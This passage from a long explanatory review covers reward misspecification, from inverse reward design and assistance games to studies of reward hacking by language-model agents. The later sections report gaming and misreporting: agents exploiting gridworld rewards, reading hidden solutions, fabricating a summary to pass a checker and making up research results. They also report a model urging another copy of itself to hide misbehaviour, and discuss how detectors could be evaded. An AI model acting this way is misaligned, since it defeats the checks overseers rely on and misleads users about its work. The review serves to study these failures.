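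The algorithm uses Alice's reward to work out what she might have expected. It assumes that the robot already knows how she pictures the world, including her mistakes. Within that picture, it finds every state that no optimal policy would visit, since she may have wanted the robot to avoid any one of them. It also finds every state that all optimal policies would visit, any of which may be part of her goal.

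The robot then looks for a real plan that avoids all the states in the first group and visits all those in the second. If there isn't one, it asks Alice about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this?" Her answers shrink the groups, and the process repeats until the robot finds a plan or determines that it can't meet her expectations. Unlike the cautious planner in Lavaland, this robot can find out whether an obstacle matters to her.

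Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of gridworld, from 3-by-3 to 12-by-12 cells, with a simulated user who was wrong about details such as obstacles or doors. In one, the user didn't know about a movable walkway. The robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid. It asked the most on an 11-by-11 grid, where the average number of questions was equivalent to 12% of the number of cells. The algorithm took less than four minutes on average even in the slowest case.

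Mechergui and Sreedharan report that inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while their own algorithm is guaranteed to violate none. But the comparison is weak evidence about inverse reward design as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built it, because Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped the posterior over rewards to save time. Instead, they gave a high reward to every state that might be a goal and a negative one to every state that might be forbidden, then planned with the result. This version also couldn't ask questions. Active inverse reward design can, so it would have been a closer match.

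The guarantee also requires the robot to be right about Alice's mistakes. Suppose that crossing the walkway would be optimal under the reward she wrote, and that the robot wrongly thinks she knows about the walkway. The robot will conclude that she doesn't object to the walkway and remove it from the list of states to avoid. It will then cross without asking her, even if she would have told it not to.

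## Moving the inference to larger environments

Errors about Alice can mislead a robot in a room of any size. In a larger environment, the calculations that inverse reward design and RLSP require also become too big to carry out.

### What a small grid provides

On a small grid, a program can list every state, the robot can predict what every action does, and someone has already chosen the features. Larger environments often don't meet these conditions. A space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten kinds of block, has 10^1100 possible arrangements. A simulated animal whose joints can bend to any angle has infinitely many states.

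Planning also takes much more computation. In one of the simulated running tasks below, a thorough planning run takes two million steps, so inverse reward design would need two billion steps to consider 1,000 alternative reward functions.

### Simulating the past backwards

RLSP sums over every past that could have led to the state the robot observes. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces this sum with a sample. Its method, Deep RLSP, works backwards from the observed state using two neural networks. An inverse policy predicts the action Alice has just taken, and an inverse dynamics model predicts the state she took it in. Alternating between them produces a possible past.

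The whole procedure goes like this:

1. Collect data by letting the simulated body move at random.
2. Train a network on the data to re-encode each state as 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. These numbers are the features.
3. Train the inverse dynamics model on the same data.
4. Pick some reward weights and train a policy that is noisily rational for them.
5. Train the inverse policy on examples of what that policy does.
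6. Simulate backwards from the observed state and count the features along the way.
7. From the points where those pasts begin, simulate forwards with the policy and count the features again.
8. Adjust the weights and return to step 4.

The adjustment is proportional to a simple difference:

average feature counts of the backward runs − average feature counts of the forward runs

In the earlier example with three routes, one of which breaks a vase, the backward runs contain no broken vases because they have to end in a room where the vase is intact. The forward runs can end anywhere, so a third of them break the vase if the current weight on breaking it is zero. The difference is 0 − 1/3, the same gradient that RLSP computes by summing over all possible pasts.

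The two methods agree here because nothing in the example happens by chance. Lindner and colleagues leave out the part of RLSP's gradient that corrects for luck, because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero over ordinary forward runs. But it may not average to zero over pasts that all end with an intact vase. For the sturdy vase that breaks only one time in ten, the exact gradient at a weight of zero is about −0.002, while the simplified one is −0.033, so a robot using the simplified gradient would mistake Alice's good luck for care. This could matter in a house, though it hardly matters in a physics simulator with almost no randomness.

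The features have to come from separate training because a single observed state contains too little information for a network to learn them.

Deep RLSP still needs a simulator that can run forwards. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting policies worked in the model but not in the actual environment. Errors in the inverse dynamics model also accumulate with each step backwards. The researchers began by simulating one step into the past and gradually increased this to ten. Simulating up to 30 steps gave worse results.

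### The cheetah, the hopper and the pendulum

The researchers first ran Deep RLSP in the rooms with the vases, train, apples and batteries. It behaved as RLSP had, including in the room with the far-away vase, where it learned nothing significant about vases. But they gave it the original hand-picked features, because nothing would lead a network to learn the location of a purple door as a separate feature. They also raised the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew that the designed reward alone led to the wrong behaviour.

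AverageFeatures, a simpler method tested in these rooms, skips simulating the past and rewards the robot for keeping the features close to those it observes. In the vase room, the count of broken vases is zero, so AverageFeatures gives that feature a weight of zero and the robot breaks the vase. Deep RLSP can learn from the zero count because its forward runs show that a vase could have been broken.

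The larger tests use the MuJoCo physics simulator. The tasks are to balance a pole (Inverted Pendulum), to make a two-legged figure run forwards or backwards (Half-Cheetah), and to make a one-legged figure hop forwards (Hopper). For each, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of it in action, and gave Deep RLSP only the snapshots.

They compared it with AverageFeatures and with Waypoints, which rewards closeness to any one of the snapshots. They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. GAIL had more information, since it received the action and the next state along with each snapshot. The table shows the average true reward over three runs with ten snapshots.

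| Task | Original policy | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −10 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −80 | −283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 58 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 709 | 784 |

Deep RLSP reached more than half of the original policy's score on both running tasks, where GAIL failed. Its pendulum score has a standard error of 333, which is consistent with one run that balanced the pole and two that dropped it. The two hopper rows are for the same policies. Deep RLSP's hopper hops but tends to fall, while GAIL's lasts longer because it stands still or topples slowly.

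AverageFeatures did about as well as Deep RLSP on most of these tasks and much better at running backwards. The running scores are therefore poor evidence that simulating the past helps. A single snapshot of a running cheetah includes the speed of every joint, so it already shows which way to run and roughly how fast.

The better evidence comes from balancing on the front leg and making big leaps, two skills that are harder to infer from a snapshot. The researchers judged the results from videos and found that neither AverageFeatures nor Waypoints produced anything like the original skills. Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from one snapshot, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. It needed 50 snapshots to match the leaps closely. The researchers also tried to measure the similarity with a second network, but the results were inconclusive.

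The inferred reward could itself be misspecified, and it worked only as long as policies did not optimise it very hard. When the researchers trained new policies on it for longer, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

### What a snapshot of a skill leaves out

These tests differ from the vase problem in what the agent has to infer. A trained policy produced every snapshot while carrying out the task that the agent then had to learn. Nobody gave the agent an incomplete reward, and its surroundings contained nothing it could damage. A lived-in house, by contrast, contains traces of many finished errands and things that people have avoided breaking, and Alice may not be doing anything relevant when the robot arrives.

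Deep RLSP supports the claim that a robot can reconstruct useful pasts without listing every possible one, at least over ten steps. It doesn't show that a robot could infer an unstated preference in a large environment. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the method to avoid side effects, but they tested this use only in the original rooms, with features chosen by hand.

### Planning for every correlated reward

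Another approach is to stay uncertain about the true reward rather than infer it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train an agent to do well under the worst of all the reward functions that agree with the designed one to a chosen degree.

They measure agreement by correlation, using a definition from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. The definition requires a reference policy, an existing, acceptable way of behaving, such as imitating human drivers. In the situations the reference policy encounters, the designed and true rewards have a correlation of r, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Elsewhere, they may differ in any way. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the designed reward earns less true reward than the reference policy.

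The agent solves:

maximise over policies [minimum over rewards R in the set of (average R under the policy)]

This looks as though it would need a search through infinitely many rewards, but the minimum has an exact formula. We can see why by scaling all rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set is then r times the designed reward plus √(1 − r²) times something unrelated to it. The worst reward chooses the unrelated part to penalise whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy. This gives:

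worst case = r × D − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − D²)

D is the new policy's average designed reward, and χ² measures how far its pattern of visits departs from the reference policy's. Suppose the new policy has a D of 1 and a χ² of 2. If r is 0.9, its worst case is 0.9 − 0.44, or about +0.46. If r is 0.4, its worst case is 0.4 − 0.92, or about −0.52. The reference policy always scores zero, so the agent should prefer the new policy only if r is above about 0.71.

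If the reference policy never touches lava, any plan that does has an infinite χ², and its worst case is unlimited. The agent should therefore avoid lava without inferring anything about Alice, but by the same reasoning it should also avoid the pot of gold.

#### How this differs from the worst case in Lavaland

This approach resembles that of the cautious robot in Lavaland, which also planned for a worst case. One reward has to apply to everything the agent does, as under the per-path rule. Scaling the rewards makes the reference policy the baseline, much as the training path was in Lavaland.

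The two methods define the set of plausible rewards differently, however. In inverse reward design, a reward is plausible if it explains why Alice chose her designed reward for the training environment over the alternatives. When every training path begins with the same gravel cell, her number for gravel couldn't have affected the robot's route, so the robot ignores it. Liu and colleagues compare the reward functions number by number, and her number for gravel counts because the reference policy crosses it. Their agent doesn't consider which other rewards she might have written, and someone has to supply r.

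In return, it avoids a planning run for each alternative reward. It trains one policy and a network that estimates how that policy's visits differ from the reference policy's.

#### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments where the designed reward was known to be flawed:

- In a motorway merging task, it measures speed instead of commuting time.
- In a pandemic simulation, it leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
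- In an insulin-dosing task, it measures the cost of treatment instead of the risk to health.
- In the tomato-watering grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, it gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In a language-model task, it comes from a small model, while a much larger one provides the true reward.

The main comparison is with occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which maximises the designed reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The last two columns use the scaled rewards and exclude situations that the reference policy never encountered.

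| Environment | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

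The max-min agent, which plans for the worst case, earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five environments. ORPO earned less than the reference policy in the pandemic simulation, which counts as reward hacking under the definition, but it earned more than the max-min agent in three of the other four.

The closest measure to a count of lava cells is the percentage of time each agent spent in situations the reference policy never encountered. In traffic, this was 0.04% for ORPO and zero for the max-min agent. In the tomato grid, it was 0.025% for ORPO and 0.001% for the max-min agent.

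Every entry in the worst-case columns is negative. A copy of the reference policy would have scored zero, so training did not find the best solution to the objective it was optimizing. The true rewards still improved, although nothing guaranteed that they would.

A second version of the method considers only weighted sums of known features, as most of the gridworld experiments do. Its worst case was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulation. These figures assume that the true reward uses the same features as the designed one. When the researchers evaluated the same agents with the features of the true reward, such as political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Leaving out a feature is a problem here too, though a smaller one in these two tests than we might have feared.

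The results depend heavily on the choice of r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in traffic, and only 0.3 and 0.4 led to more true reward than the reference policy. In the tomato grid, the true reward was 8.24 with r at 0.4, but only 0.13 at 0.1 and 0.37 at 0.9. They chose the value with the best worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, but they say there is no principled way to select r. They suggest estimating it from true rewards if some are available.

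This work shows that planning for a worst case is feasible in much larger environments than Lavaland. Its agent doesn't infer what Alice wants from the reward she wrote, so the work adds no evidence that a robot can do this.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

An agent can also stay unsure of the goal and keep learning about it while it works. An assistance game models this. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows it at first. The assistant has a reason to watch her because her actions are evidence about the reward it will receive.

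Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used small grids and about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in the block-filled environment described earlier, which is based on the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct block placed or removed earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

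The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns from reward by trial and error. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because it didn't know the goal and most blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

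AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. The algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. The search requires estimates of what the person will do and what each move is worth, and both depend on the hidden blueprint. A neural network therefore predicts the person's next action and the probability of each kind of block at each position. It is trained on simulated games, where its predictions can be checked against the blueprint. The program never has to list the possible houses or calculate a normalising constant.

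With a simulated person, the PPO assistant built at most 7% of the house, even with the remedies. AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

#### The model of the builder

The simulated person also had to resemble real ones. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of them. One was trained to approximate noisy rationality, the assumption behind most of the gridworld experiments. It predicted people's actions far worse than models that imitated them. Its average error on a logarithmic scale was 12.2, compared with 1.9 for the best imitator. It also finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%.

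This is more direct evidence about human-model error than the gridworlds provided, because it compares the assumption with recorded behaviour. A noisier version of the assumption might have fitted better. The researchers got the most helpful assistants from models that combined imitation with planning. These models predicted people well and built at about the same speed as them.

They then tested the assistant with new participants. After a practice round, each participant built the same house once alone and once with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of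 the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

So an agent can act usefully while unsure which of an enormous number of goals is correct, and it can learn from a correction that covers only part of its mistake. But the game doesn't include the original problem, in which a designer writes a reward that leaves something out, such as lava. The person has a complete blueprint in front of her, so she can't forget anything. The assistant learned from similar houses, and the true reward always has the form it expects.

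#### Limits on the best possible assistant

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how much of this difficulty any algorithm could remove. In each round of their simplified game, a person with a private preference acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With only ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, the game has 10^20 joint strategies.

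They give efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed joint strategy would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. This limit comes from the hardest games, so an algorithm might still do better where goals have a lot of structure, as houses do.

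The positive result requires more of Alice than the earlier methods do, because she has to follow a learning algorithm of her own. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also let the assistant see, after every round, the true reward it earned, whereas a robot that has only Alice's written reward never gets that feedback.

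## Whether language-model agents infer the intended goal and act on it

The robots in the earlier experiments acted on whatever they inferred about Alice's wishes, even when they misunderstood her. Inverse reward design and RLSP both pass the inferred reward to a planner, so a robot that infers that Alice dislikes lava will try to avoid it. Language models have no built-in link between what they infer about people's wishes and what they do. They learn a great deal about what people usually want from very large amounts of text before anyone gives them a task, but a model that correctly predicts that Alice would object to something may still do it.

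When a language-model agent does something its user didn't want, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted, understood but pursued something else, or tried to do the right thing and lacked the skill. A clearer prompt should help with a misunderstanding but might do little about the other two problems.

### Gridworlds without a stated goal

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, published in June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao tested four models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version reasons at much greater length before it acts. Each model played 100 episodes of each grid, spread over five random seeds.

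The prompt showed the grid as text, identified the agent's symbol and listed the four moves. It didn't state a goal, mention a reward or explain the other symbols. The researchers wanted to keep the models from recalling the published grids and their safe solutions. The observed reward here corresponds to the designed reward, and the hidden reward to the true reward.

| Grid | Score | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
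|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | observed | 14.8 | 28.1 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| | hidden | 0.4 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| Box in the way | observed | 37.4 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 32.3 |
| | hidden | 28.5 | 34.8 | 34.1 | 22.8 |
| Boat Race | observed | −19.0 | 9.4 | −19.9 | 24.1 |
| | hidden | −14.0 | 12.7 | −9.1 | 48.4 |

On another grid, GPT-5-mini correctly inferred that the letter L meant lava and tried to go around it, without being told what L stood for or that lava was bad. The Lavaland robot lacked this knowledge. GPT-5-mini still averaged −34 on that grid. In one failed episode it aimed for the gap beside the lava, but it miscounted the columns, wrongly placed itself below the gap and walked into the lava.

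### What the gap between the scores measures

In the Absent Supervisor gridworld, a shortcut to the goal crosses a hazardous tile. The hidden reward always penalises crossing it, but the observed reward does so only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao count gaps like this as specification gaming, or reward hacking.

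But the size of the gap can't settle the question. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 40 points by either route, stepping on the tile subtracts 30, and a supervisor is present in half the episodes. These figures are rough, but the scores from individual seeds fit a penalty of 30.

| When the agent takes the shortcut | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 25 | 10 |
| Only when nobody is watching | 40 | 25 |
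| Never | 40 | 40 |

The gap is 15 in both of the first two rows, but only an agent in the second row exploits the supervisor's absence. GPT-5-mini and both Qwen models scored close to the first row, and GPT-4.1-mini scored worse. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there, so they lost observed reward too. The most likely explanation is that they didn't know the tile was bad.

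The grid where a box blocks the way is the closest of the three to the vase problem. If the hidden ten-point penalty for a box in a corner accounts for the whole gap, GPT-5-mini left the box in a corner in about 64 of its 100 episodes, Qwen3 Instruct in 83, GPT-4.1-mini in 89 and Qwen3 Thinking in 95. Qwen3 Thinking's gap was close to the largest possible on this grid, though Çağatan and Zhao don't regard the gap here as large.

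This doesn't show that language models are indifferent to side effects. The prompt didn't identify the symbol as a box, and even a person who recognised it might not see why a box shouldn't be in a corner, so knowing that people dislike broken vases is of little help.

Boat Race is even harder to interpret as reward hacking. The agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. GPT-5-mini ended one episode by stepping back and forth between two cells, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. But nobody had told it that the arrows were worth anything, so it may have been stuck. All four models also earned a higher hidden reward than observed reward, the opposite of what we'd expect from reward hacking.

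An agent can also behave as intended without understanding the goal. One grid has a tile that may shut the agent down, and the hidden reward favours agents that don't try to avoid this. Qwen3 Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum, because it misunderstood the grid. Its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and after the shutdown concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

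### Telling the model the goal

Çağatan and Zhao used Boat Race to test the possible objection that their prompts were too vague. When they told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3 Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction. They conclude that vagueness isn't the main problem, since a capable model can work out the task from the grid.

Another interpretation is that failing to infer the goal explains a good part of Qwen3 Instruct's result, since one added instruction closed just over half the gap between the two models (31 of 57 points). The rest of the gap could equally reflect a lack of motivation or a lack of skill at steering, and we can't distinguish these by comparing a model that knows the goal with a different model that doesn't. Extra room to reason doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3 Instruct scored −10.2 when it had the same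 output limit as Qwen3 Thinking and still no stated goal.

The test also covered only one model on one grid. We'd learn more if the researchers asked every model to identify the intended goal, then told it the goal and checked whether its behaviour changed. None of the four models was among the strongest of its time, so we may not be able to infer much about newer systems from their failures of skill.

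### Training on the visible reward

In a second set of experiments, Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the observed reward. Training widened the gap between the observed and hidden rewards but didn't lower the hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model started at −62.5 on both. Its observed reward had reached about 40 and its hidden reward about 25 when training stopped because the computing budget ran out. Two of the three runs with the seven-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward near 25 and a hidden reward near 10.

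Going by the table above, the smaller model always took the shortcut, while the larger model's scores match those of an agent that takes it only when nobody is watching. If the larger model does act this way, its behavior is the clearest case of reward hacking in the study.

In Boat Race, both models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22 and their hidden reward to about zero, from −23 and −29. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models settled on the trick before trying a full lap. But Qwen3 Thinking's nearly perfect laps had earned an observed reward of only 24, so a model that discovered laps would have gained only about two points and had little incentive to switch.

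None of the four changes tested removed the exploits: giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and adding randomness to its choices. These are ways to help an agent find more of the reward it has, and they provide no information about what the designer left out.

### Exploits that models know are unwanted

Telling the model outright that an exploit isn't allowed is a better way to separate understanding from motivation, because it leaves the model much less to infer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text versions of Wordle and two other puzzles. It gave each model access to files that included the hidden solution and a flaw in the game's code, then automatically recorded whether the model used either one.

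All five models in this test exploited the game less often when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade exploits, but the rate didn't fall to zero. The drop suggests that some of the exploits came from not knowing, or not considering, that they were unwanted. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for most of the remaining exploits. It may explain a few, because the program counts any reading of the solution file as an exploit, even by a model that opened it while looking around.

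Models also exploited the puzzles more often as they got harder. A user who allows fewer guesses in Wordle still wants the same thing from the game, so failures to infer her wishes shouldn't become more common. It looks more as if the models had an honest method and switched to exploiting the puzzle when that method stopped working.

A wider test covered 12 models and 21 games. On average, models read a hidden solution in 12.7% of runs and exploited a flaw in the game's code in 34.8%. GPT-5.4 never read the solution but exploited the code in 28% of runs. Models may hold back more when an exploit is clearly cheating, as reading the solution is, than when a player could argue that anything the code permits is part of the game. Some exploits may also just be easier to find.

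*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looks for specification gaming in eight settings, most of which don't involve code. In one, a model has to complete a list of tasks, such as summarising articles, but the file for one task is empty. The model is told that a loose automatic check will confirm that every task has an answer in the right format. After finding that the file was empty and reading the scoring program, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of an article that didn't exist, which a user is very unlikely to want.

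In most of the eight settings, every leading model that was tested exploited the task at least sometimes. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of the task, or letting it give up, made this much less common but didn't stop it.

The researchers also compared six models at low and high reasoning effort. If models exploit tasks on impulse, more reasoning should reduce the exploitation, but if they do it deliberately, more reasoning could increase it. All six exploited tasks more at high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited tasks as much or more with no reasoning at all. Overall, the results tentatively suggest that the exploitation is deliberate, but they do not establish it.

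There is stronger evidence that training affects how often models exploit tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The further-trained models exploited tasks between 32% and 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding settings, which resemble the training problems, and 43% elsewhere. Training on maths and code seems unlikely to have made the models worse at understanding users, so it probably changed how they acted on that understanding. But it also made them more capable, and some of the original models couldn't get far enough into a task to exploit it.

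### Cheating and concealment in a stronger model

More capable systems still have these problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. In some tasks, for example, the model obtained information about the answer that the task was supposed to hide.

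METR wanted to estimate how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, the model could complete half the time. The answer depended on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these a reliable measurement, but they show how much a visible score can differ from the intended one on realistic work.

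Attempts at concealment are more telling, because a model that believed it was doing what people wanted would have no obvious reason to hide its behaviour. OpenAI shared reports of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation cases of the model cheating on tasks and making up research results.

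METR's account is limited as evidence about the model's motivation. METR concentrated on what the model could do, and the account doesn't describe telling the model that a particular exploit was unwanted and then measuring how its behavior changed. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

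METR is somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a later model cheated much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Like the agent that misread the shutdown tile, a model that had learned this would score well without pursuing the intended goal.

Detecting exploits depends heavily on what models write about their own reasoning. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small program to recognise exploits in records of agents working at a computer terminal. When set to raise a false alarm on 5% of honest runs, it caught 83% of the exploits, while a version trained without the agents' written reasoning caught 23%. A model that learned to write different reasoning could therefore be harder to catch.

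### The prompt as a lossy version of intent

Belenky and colleagues also propose an explanation for these exploits. A user's intention includes things she takes for granted and alternatives she has already rejected. The agent works from her prompt, which is a "lossy projection" of that intention because some of it is lost when she puts it into words. In their scheme, the prompt corresponds to the designed reward and the intention to the true reward, and an agent that satisfies the prompt while violating the intention is reward hacking.

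This restates the problem that inverse reward design began with, but not the solution, because it has no account of how likely a person with a given intention is to write a given prompt. Belenky and colleagues ask what a user must have left unsaid for an exploit to be the best response to her prompt, which they call an inverse question. They suggest studying it by labelling a collection of known exploits, but they don't build a method that an agent could use to answer it while working.

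We can adapt the formula from inverse reward design to see what such a method would need:

P(prompt | intention) ∝ exp(β × value of the resulting behaviour, in the situations she had in mind)

Suppose Alice asks an agent to make a program's tests pass. She probably wants a working program, but she might care only about the tests. Based on its general knowledge of people, the agent assigns these possibilities probabilities of 95% and 5%. Alice could have added a line telling it not to alter the tests, but didn't.

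If it never occurred to her that the agent might alter the tests, she would have thought the extra line made no difference. In that case, its absence is no evidence about what she wants, and the probability that she wants a working program stays at 95%.

Now suppose the agent wrongly assumes that Alice had thought of including the line, and let β be 1. If she wanted a working program, leaving the line out would have lost her 2 points, and if she cared only about the tests, including it would have lost her 1. Her actual prompt then has a probability of 0.12 under the first intention and 0.73 under the second. The agent therefore takes the omission as evidence that she cares only about the tests, and the probability it assigns to her wanting a working program falls to 76%.

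Inverse reward design explains why an omission from the reward function may not show that the designer is indifferent, but it had to start from an arbitrary prior about lava. A language model can supply a much better prior. The inference still changes only what the agent believes, so it wouldn't help with a model that knows an exploit is unwanted and uses it anyway.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the same ideas. It describes the reward signals used to train language models as compressed versions of what people want. For instance, a sound proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and training pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. This explains why exploits appear, but an agent couldn't identify Alice's true reward from this account alone, because many possible true rewards fit the reward she designed.

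*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown to the agent and the written reward as an approximation of it, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did. But it assumes that, for a given true reward, the written one doesn't depend on the environment. An agent that assumed this couldn't use Alice's training map to work out which of her numbers she had reason to get right.

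*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a method closer to practice. It trains a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, to favour answers that fit the intention behind the prompt. The method represents this intention as a hidden variable and uses a decoder to connect each answer back to the prompt. This could help against answers that score well for reasons unrelated to the request. But the method assumes that the hidden variable captures everything the prompt conveys about what the person wants. It also derives the variable from the prompt alone, so the variable may omit the vase if Alice forgot to mention it.
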